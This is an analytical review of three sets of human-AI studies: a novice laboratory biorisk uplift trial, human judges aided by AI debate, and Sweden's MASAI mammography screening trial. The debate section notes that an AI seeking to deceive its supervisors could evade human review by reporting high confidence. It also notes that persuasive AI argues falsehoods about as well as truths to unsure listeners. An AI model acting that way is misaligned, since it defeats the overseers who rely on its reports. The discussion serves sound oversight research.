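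Under the planning assumptions, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. But only five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group needed 13 finishers for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. With the stricter exact test they used in the analysis, power was closer to 25%. By the conventions in the first section, reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate would take about 320 people per group.

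Still, the trial does rule out the gain of 15 percentage points that the forecasters expected from AI, which is well outside the interval. But they also expected AI to slightly more than double the completion rate, and a ratio of 2.3 is inside the interval for the ratio. Whether the trial contradicts their forecast therefore depends on whether AI's benefit is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra people would succeed, but it applies to another group only if that group would have a similarly low completion rate without AI.

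The two upper limits shouldn't be combined. A ratio as high as 2.62 is plausible only if the true rate without AI is below 6.6%. At 6.6%, that ratio would mean that about 17% of people finish with AI, and a true rate of 17% would almost never produce only four finishers out of 77.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Most of the other measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant. The closest to significance was 68.8% for the AI group against 55.3% for the control group (p = .059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = .025).

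Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests because, they argued, each task involves a different skill. That is a good reason to report the tasks separately, but a reader who singles out the best of the four results still has to adjust for that selection. A simple correction for four tests would raise that result's p-value from .025 to .10.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. AI multiplied success on the core tasks by an estimated 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 (if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range). For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

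These are probably the best available estimates of a modest effect, but the researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. For the typical-task figure, they also generalised from only five tasks, much as the larger Hanabi study generalised from eight agents.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This count is weaker evidence than it seems because the stages are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task has passed the fourth, so one early lead can be counted several times, and the same people appear in every task. A model of how far people got in each task gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. That seems fair, since a small benefit is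 more likely than none and the primary outcome was too hard to achieve for such a benefit to show up in it.

Tasks can also be too easy to show a benefit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people did basic tasks with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did well, so AI had little room to help. Both studies found no significant benefit, for opposite reasons, and neither shows that AI is useless in a laboratory.

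### What a developer published about its own trial

A July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. This was the trial from the first section with 8 to 10 people per group, which Anthropic describes in the system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In this written exercise, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

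The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided the Opus 4 average by the control average to get an uplift of 2.53. It considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 or below and significantly higher at 5 or above. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and released Opus 4 with them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, quote Anthropic describing this decision as "a precautionary and provisional action".

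The section on the trial doesn't define the ±, and the strength of the evidence depends on what it means. The table gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift under each of three common meanings, assuming nine people per group.

| If ± means | Interval for the uplift of 2.53 |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| A 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
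| The standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three intervals include the 2.8 threshold, so the trial could not have shown that the uplift was acceptable. If the last meaning is right, the trial could not even have distinguished no uplift from an uplift of 5. Anthropic's cautious decision was reasonable under any of the three meanings.

Anthropic also left out the grading rubric, which affects the size of the uplift as well as its precision. If the rubric had included a few more easy items that earned everyone another 10 points, the averages would have been 35% and 73%, and the uplift would have fallen from 2.53 to 2.1 without any change in what AI contributed. Readers can learn little from a threshold for this ratio unless they know what earns the points.

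The system card also does not state the exact size of each group, whether Anthropic assigned people at random, or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. It calls the participants novices but does not describe their training.

The section gives no reason for these omissions. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic cites the danger of spreading hazardous knowledge to explain the design of another biology test, and says it doesn't publish nuclear results because it must protect sensitive information. Publishing a rubric for attack plans could plainly be dangerous, but the same isn't true of group sizes or the meaning of a ± sign. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board review the risks of publication and still released their counts, intervals, analysis plan and code. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations,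 though it initially covers benchmarks and not human trials.

The laboratory trial also had ties to the industry. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. The funders advised on the design but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over it.

### The case for reassurance

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices in the trial with access to o3 and similar models did not complete the core tasks noticeably more often than novices with a search engine. Righetti reports that this surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

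Some written tests of novices also suggest a larger benefit than is consistent with the laboratory trial. One study reported that novices answered biology questions on a computer 4.16 times as accurately with AI. The newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices were still wrong most of the time. A fourfold gain is outside the laboratory trial's interval, so a ratio from a computer-based test should not be used to predict what people can do in a laboratory.

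But the laboratory trial does not contradict every written test, since Anthropic's uplift of 2.53 falls just inside the laboratory trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The two trials also measured different things. Anthropic gave partial credit for a plan, while the laboratory trial required people to finish. The general warning that written tests overstate practical help is reasonable, but this trial can't show by how much.

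### The case against reassurance

Righetti counts four new leading models launched during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to new releases from the three companies, but GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to have much influence. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models that participants had used for most of the trial were no longer the best available.

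In a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and performed much worse than the 2026 models when prompts were poorly written.

They also re-counted the results of one task. Under the original coding, 56 people started the practical work with the right plan, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, which puts the practical success rate as high as 41%. Bad advice may therefore have caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. This weakens the argument that the need for practical skill will keep protecting against misuse as models improve, though it doesn't show how novices would do with a newer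 model.

Participants may also have been poor at using AI. All of them had four hours of general training before random assignment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. On the one task where the researchers checked, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful. That comparison can't show whether practice would help, because people who are struggling may use AI more.

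Paid volunteers may not represent people who intend to cause harm. The trial allowed at most 156 hours of work, and participants were not supposed to study the tasks between sessions. Somebody set on causing harm could take longer, practise more and recruit a friend who knows some biology. However, the participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one project. The trial could therefore understate or overstate what such a person could achieve, and nobody knows which is more likely.

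The trial also compared averages, but an attack might need only one unusually capable person. Nine finishers are far too few to show whether AI helps such people more than others. The trial deliberately excluded people with real expertise, who may be the first that AI could help to do something dangerous. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the uplift limited for people who lack the ability to develop biological weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have expertise.

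### Using the result in a release decision

The trial supports the narrow claim that, over eight weeks, mid-2025 models probably did not raise the share of novices who completed this set of tasks by more than about 7 percentage points. A developer could cite that as one reason to think that releasing a model of that generation would not suddenly make novices competent in a laboratory. The result would not be a good reason to release a model from late 2026, because Anthropic already treats several of its newer models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds.

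Even the narrow claim depends on a judgement about how much uplift is too much. The upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic set that threshold for its own risk analysis, and the laboratory trial was not designed to test it. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers avoid this problem by setting the largest tolerable difference before anyone sees the data.

Timing is harder to fix. Righetti writes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but this trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 before the first session began. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model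 already in use. Righetti acknowledges that this works only if the release can be reversed and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It therefore wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

The next trial can start from a measured completion rate instead of a guess. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. But if researchers keep the same primary outcome and again recruit about 75 people per group, they will probably fail to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. They need either several hundred people per group or an outcome that more than one in fifteen novices can reach.

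## Human judges helped by debating AI: evidence about oversight

The laboratory trial measured what people can do with an AI's help. Safety also depends on whether people can tell when an AI is wrong, including on subjects it knows better than they do. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to help people judge this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides which is right. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. If that is true, the debater with the right answer has an advantage, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful.

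### Judging a story without reading it

To test this, researchers need questions that they can score but the judges can't answer unaided. Most have used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, many of them about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In the usual design, only the debaters can read the story, and general knowledge is little help to the judge because the stories are fiction. Each debater defends one of two answers and may quote from the story, and the software marks quotations that match the text word for word.

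The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question to consult the story and choose an answer. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw excerpts that professional writers had chosen to support each answer, and in a third they saw a short argument for each answer as well. The excerpts improved accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further.

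The arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They tested 32 judges, kept the best 16 and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Under the ordinary rules, judges chose the right answer 72% to 73% of the time with arguments and 75% without. The difference was not significant, but the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis included only 13 judges, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

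### Longer debates with the text hidden

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judges. Judges could question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Nineteen people, most of them experienced in competitive debating, served as both debaters and judges.

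With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). With GPT-4 as the expert, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. Consistent with this, human experts arguing for a wrong answer in consultancies fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. But the difference between debate's 10-point advantage with human experts and its 2-point disadvantage with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .14).

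Even the 10-point lead is uncertain. The test treats all 250 sessions with human experts as independent, although they came from the same 19 people. If the standard error were 5% larger, p would exceed .05. The team also introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began. Judges had more practice by then, which should have helped consultancy, but the mix of participants had also changed. Michael and colleagues acknowledge these problems and ran additional checks.

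*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters throughout and found a clearer benefit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. In 953 test judgements, people were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they only read a transcript.

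### Judges with opinions, and judges who see one debate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 because people have no reason to hold strong views about an obscure story. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser, and cited sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with one adviser.

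Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is fairly robust. Each person made several judgements, but p is still about .04 if a person's judgements correlate at 0.2. The reported averages imply that all 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. This probably matters little, because initial accuracy was similar in the two conditions. Debate's lead was larger for people with mainstream views (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points), but this difference was not significant (p = .13).

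In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited enough people that each saw only one debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Among 92 people who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = .028). Among 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

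The 16-point rise probably exaggerates the benefit, because those 92 people started below chance. Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it in a group or with AI. For all 324 combined, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is 10 points higher than with a single adviser. That difference is not significant (p ≈ .11), because the adviser condition had only 80 people. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 400 people per condition.

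The changes of mind are more persuasive, because debate seems to have moved people towards the truth. Of the 92 people who saw a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four did the reverse. With a single adviser, the changes were about even, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

Debaters can also win votes through presentation. In a preregistered experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side's speeches used a style designed to exploit a common bias. The style moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulative writing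 in general may have less effect.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been harder.

### Why the results differ

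The table compares the studies that included a single adviser. The last column gives debate's lead in percentage points.

| Study | Judges | Selection or training | Evidence judges saw | Accuracy with debate | Lead over one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 19 | Mostly experienced debaters | Checked quotations | 84% | 10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 19 | Mostly experienced debaters | Checked quotations | 78% | −2 |
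| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Trained, chosen from 30 | Checked quotations | 88% | 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Chosen for their beliefs | Cited sources | 70% | 10 |
| Carro and colleagues | 324 with debate, 80 with an adviser | None | Debaters' own claims | 59% | 10 |

Four of the five leads are about 10 points. Each estimate is uncertain, so such close agreement is partly luck, but these four comparisons used quite different judges and questions. The judges' accuracy varied much more, from 59% to 88%.

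The best explanation for the negative 2022 results is that judges could look at the story. They also had the key excerpts in both relevant conditions, so the arguments could only help them interpret evidence they already had. In the later story experiments, judges learned about the text only through the debaters. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because debate may help people mainly when it gives them information they lack.

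Feedback does not explain the difference. The 2022 crowdworkers learned after every question whether they were right, and their accuracy rose by about 4 points in each condition, but the arguments still didn't help. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback during the test and still found a benefit. However, their judges had practised for weeks, which may have raised accuracy in every condition.

Longer debates may help judges a little. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. But that was only about six debates, and adding rebuttals in a 2022 study made no difference.

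Checked quotations probably matter more. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supports it. Carro's debaters used a much newer model but had no checked quotations, and their judges were far less accurate. Those judges were also untrained and the questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give the same debaters checked quotations in half of their debates.

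In Michael's study, judges did worse with a single human adviser than with two debaters, even though the advisers quoted more of the story per round than both debaters together. The amount of quoted text therefore does not explain debate's advantage. An adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that disproves it, but an opponent in a debate has a strong reason to quote it.

### An adviser who is wrong half of the time

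Debate's lead depends heavily on how often the single adviser argues for the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when it didn't. If the adviser defends the truth in a proportion q of cases, then

accuracy with one adviser = 84q + 37(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, this gives the 60% that Rahman and colleagues observed. It reaches debate's 70% when q is about 0.7, so an adviser who was right more often than that would have helped people at least as much as the debate did. For the human experts in Michael's study, the break-even point is a q of about 0.86. These are rough estimates, because people might change how much they trust an adviser once they know its record.

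An ordinary chatbot may well exceed 70% on everyday questions, so these studies don't show that people looking up facts should have two chatbots argue. The unreliable adviser stands in for an AI that developers can't trust. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case version of training a model on human ratings, where the model may learn to sound right rather than be right. Such an adviser is a reasonable comparison for an oversight method, but it makes debate look more useful than it would be with a mostly honest system.

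Debate can also be compared with giving the judge separate cases from two advisers, one for each answer, who never reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two separate advisers and 65.7% with debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing both sides accounted for most of debate's lead over a single adviser on hard questions and nearly all of it on easy ones. None of the studies in the table ran this comparison with people, so it is unclear whether human judges need a debate or just two opposing opinions.

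### AI judges are not a substitute

Many debate experiments use only AI judges, which are cheap. Like the simulated patients in the medical study, AI judges can be a misleading guide to how people would perform. In Khan's study, the conditions ranked in the same order by accuracy for people and AI judges, but the AI judges were right only 76% of the time with debate and 54% with one adviser. Debate's advantage over one adviser was 22 percentage points with AI judges and 10 with people.

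AI and human judges can also be similarly accurate yet often reach different verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did (69.8% against 70.1%), but when it judged the same debates, it agreed with the human verdict only 68% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. This raised its accuracy with debate to as much as 78.5% but did not make it a better imitation of the participants. It agreed with them 66% of the time, hardly above the 61% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

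Carro and colleagues found that whether debate helps can depend on which AI is judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that change was not statistically significant. The larger models also answered most of the questions correctly before the debate, while people started at about chance. An experiment with AI judges can show whether a training method works with those judges, but not whether a person could supervise the same debaters.

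### Combining human and AI ratings

People can also split the work of checking with an AI, instead of judging a debate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers used the human vote only on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3% (p = .012).

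When raters could also see the AI's search results and selected evidence, the combined figure reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much, which fits the 2022 finding that excerpts helped people but arguments didn't. But as raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, a change that a single-session study would have missed.

The combined ratings achieved human-AI synergy, but the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even perfect sorting of items between people and the AI could have added at most 8.9 points.

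Sorting by confidence also offers little protection against an AI that is confidently wrong. In Jain's study, 85% of the sentences never reached a human rater, and they included roughly 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes. A system trying to deceive its supervisors could avoid human review by reporting high confidence.

### Judges who know much less than the debaters

Human judges do better with two opposing AIs than with one that may be lying, particularly when they can trust the quotations. This is reasonably well supported, because several teams have found it with different kinds of question. The early negative results add some credibility, since Samuel Bowman worked on both 2022 studies, which reported that debate had failed, as well as on Michael's and Khan's studies.

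The evidence does not support relying on a human judge to catch most errors by today's most capable AI systems. Even Khan's trained judges chose the wrong answer 12% of the time, and the questions were about stories that any of them could have understood by reading. AI debaters now know far more than their judges and can be more persuasive than skilled people. On a question about advanced mathematics or virology, a judge may not understand the decisive evidence even when a debater quotes it accurately.

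Debate is useful only when there is some gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers. But hiding a story from the judge tests only one kind of gap, and no human-judge study has measured how judges' accuracy changes as the debaters' advantage in reasoning grows.

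More persuasive debaters could make judges more or less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. They did not test this trend with people, and their debaters were models already trained to be fairly honest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its experiments, where people heard no opposing debater, AI was more persuasive than human persuaders overall, but arguing for the truth gave it a smaller advantage. When listeners were unsure of the answer, AI was as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth.

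Debate is supposed to help unsure listeners. The switches in Carro's study suggest that an opponent may restore the advantage of telling the truth, but Liu's experiment shows that an opponent doesn't cancel the effect of a manipulative style. Before relying on human judges, a developer would need to test them against its own strongest debaters, including ones trained to win with the wrong answer.

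## Breast screening in Sweden: a trial large enough to test safety

In the debate experiments, researchers knew the right answer to every question, so they could count a judge's mistakes immediately. When radiologists check mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), nobody knows the right answers in advance. If they miss a cancer, the woman receives a clear result, and the mistake may stay hidden until she develops symptoms. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial waited two years to count these cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

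The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram at these sites, as in most European programmes. Software randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to this double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading.

### How the AI score divided the work

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

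1. A commercial program, Transpara 1.7, gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to display the marks only at the end of their reading.
4. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists were supposed to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
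5. The radiologists cleared the woman, recalled her or referred a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

Only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, so most had a single reader. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692. An interim report on the first 80,033 women had found the same reduction, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026). These figures count readings, not hours, so the percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller than 44%.

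The AI never cleared a woman by itself, and radiologists often overruled it, recalling only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as highest risk.

### Counting what the radiologists missed

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Counting the cancers found at screening doesn't measure how many were missed, and a single radiologist might miss more by looking less carefully after seeing a low AI score. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The experiment deliberately included many AI errors, so it shows that AI can mislead experienced readers but not how often it does so in ordinary work. If this happened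 often in Sweden, interval cancers should have increased.

Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so not every one is a mistake. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a press release from The Lancet, reports that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the previous mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined 46 cases from three-dimensional mammography and judged that 17% had been missed, 41% had not been visible, and the rest had shown only minimal signs. Random assignment should divide the invisible cancers evenly between groups, but these cancers still make it harder to detect a change in the number of mistakes.

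### Testing for "not much worse"

As with the novices in the laboratory, finding no significant difference would not show that AI is safe. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a tolerable amount, called the margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the whole confidence interval for its rate of interval cancers was below 1.20 times the standard rate.

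There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, and its 95% confidence interval depends mainly on the number of cancers:

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

The upper limit of the confidence interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The trial did not show that it was better, because the interval includes 1 (p = .41). The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, or from 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000 women screened.

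The trial passed narrowly, since two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21. Despite the trial's size, its main result depends on only 175 interval cancers. If AI made no difference, a trial with that many would pass less than a quarter of the time, and a trial would need about 540,000 women to have an 80% chance of passing. Hernström and colleagues report a planned sample of 100,000, so the planners presumably expected AI to reduce interval cancers, or expected more interval cancers overall.

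The 20% margin is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose that 25 of every 100 interval cancers were visible at the earlier screening. An increase from 100 interval cancers to 120 could then mean that radiologists had missed 45 visible cancers instead of 25, which is 80% more. The other results make such a large increase unlikely, but the margin would have allowed it.

### What the other results support

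| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = .031 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | Ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |

The evidence on false alarms is strong, because the data rule out an increase of more than about 11%. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and 76 of these extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

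Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. The difference is good evidence that AI-supported reading detects more cancer, but sensitivity can rise even if screening prevents no additional interval cancers. The AI group had 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Without AI, many of the additional cancers would probably have come to light more than two years later, if ever. Adding 65 such cancers to the standard group's 262 would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%, even with the same 93 interval cancers.

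Finding a cancer years earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to unnecessary treatment. The evidence on which kind AI found is mixed. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly. But AI-supported reading did not find more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that cause most concern about overtreatment. It also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without AI. The next screening round should help show which kind AI found, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if they had already caught some early. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

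The press release overstates the evidence in saying that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel described that reduction as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). The evidence for the press release's headline about fewer aggressive and advanced cancers is also weak. The largest of those differences was 43 interval cancers of more aggressive types with AI and 59 without, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .11).

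### Why the trial is credible

The team registered the trial and specified the main outcome and analyses in its protocol. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial but had no part in its design or analysis. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to take part, so refusals could have caused very little of the kind of selection that spoiled METR's second programming experiment.

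The users were 16 radiologists doing their normal jobs, and their decisions affected real patients. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. As in METR's first trial, the confidence interval applies better to the participants than to their profession in general.

Radiologists knew which group they were reading for, but their opinion of AI could hardly have influenced the count of interval cancers, which came from later diagnoses in medical and registry records. The AI version stayed the same throughout, so the result applies to a specific product. The follow-up was long enough for missed cancers to appear.

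However, using the same radiologists in both groups could have made AI look better than it was. If regular work with AI made them worse at reading without it, the standard group would do badly. Sánchez describes a study of 19 Polish endoscopists, whose detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of procedures after their centres introduced AI. That study was not randomised, and nothing in the MASAI results points to a similar loss of skill, but the trial's design can't rule it out.

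Radiologists may also have become better at using the AI. AI-supported reading found about 20% more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,033 women and 29% more in the whole trial, which implies about 60% more among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and trusted it more as they saw the results of their recalls. This is plausible, but the increase could be due to chance (p ≈ .13).

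The trial compared two ways of organising the work, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It also can't show human-AI synergy, because it had no AI-alone group.

### Results from other programmes

MASAI covered one country, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. Less experienced readers might follow bad advice from the AI more often.

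In most studies elsewhere, AI did not reduce the number of cancers found, but the size of any gain varied. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's programme, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after AI was introduced. Neither study was randomised. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study with a 13.8% gain in detection and another Swedish study in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed detection by only 4%.

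Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found practically no difference in detection (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Some of the studies were prospective and others retrospective, and they used AI in several ways. MASAI's 29% gain may therefore depend on how its radiologists used the AI, and another programme shouldn't expect the same gain just from buying the software.

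Human reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings from AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested AI in place of the second reader on past mammograms from 50,000 women in Britain. When human reviewers settled disagreements, they removed false alarms but also overruled the AI on some cancers that were diagnosed later.

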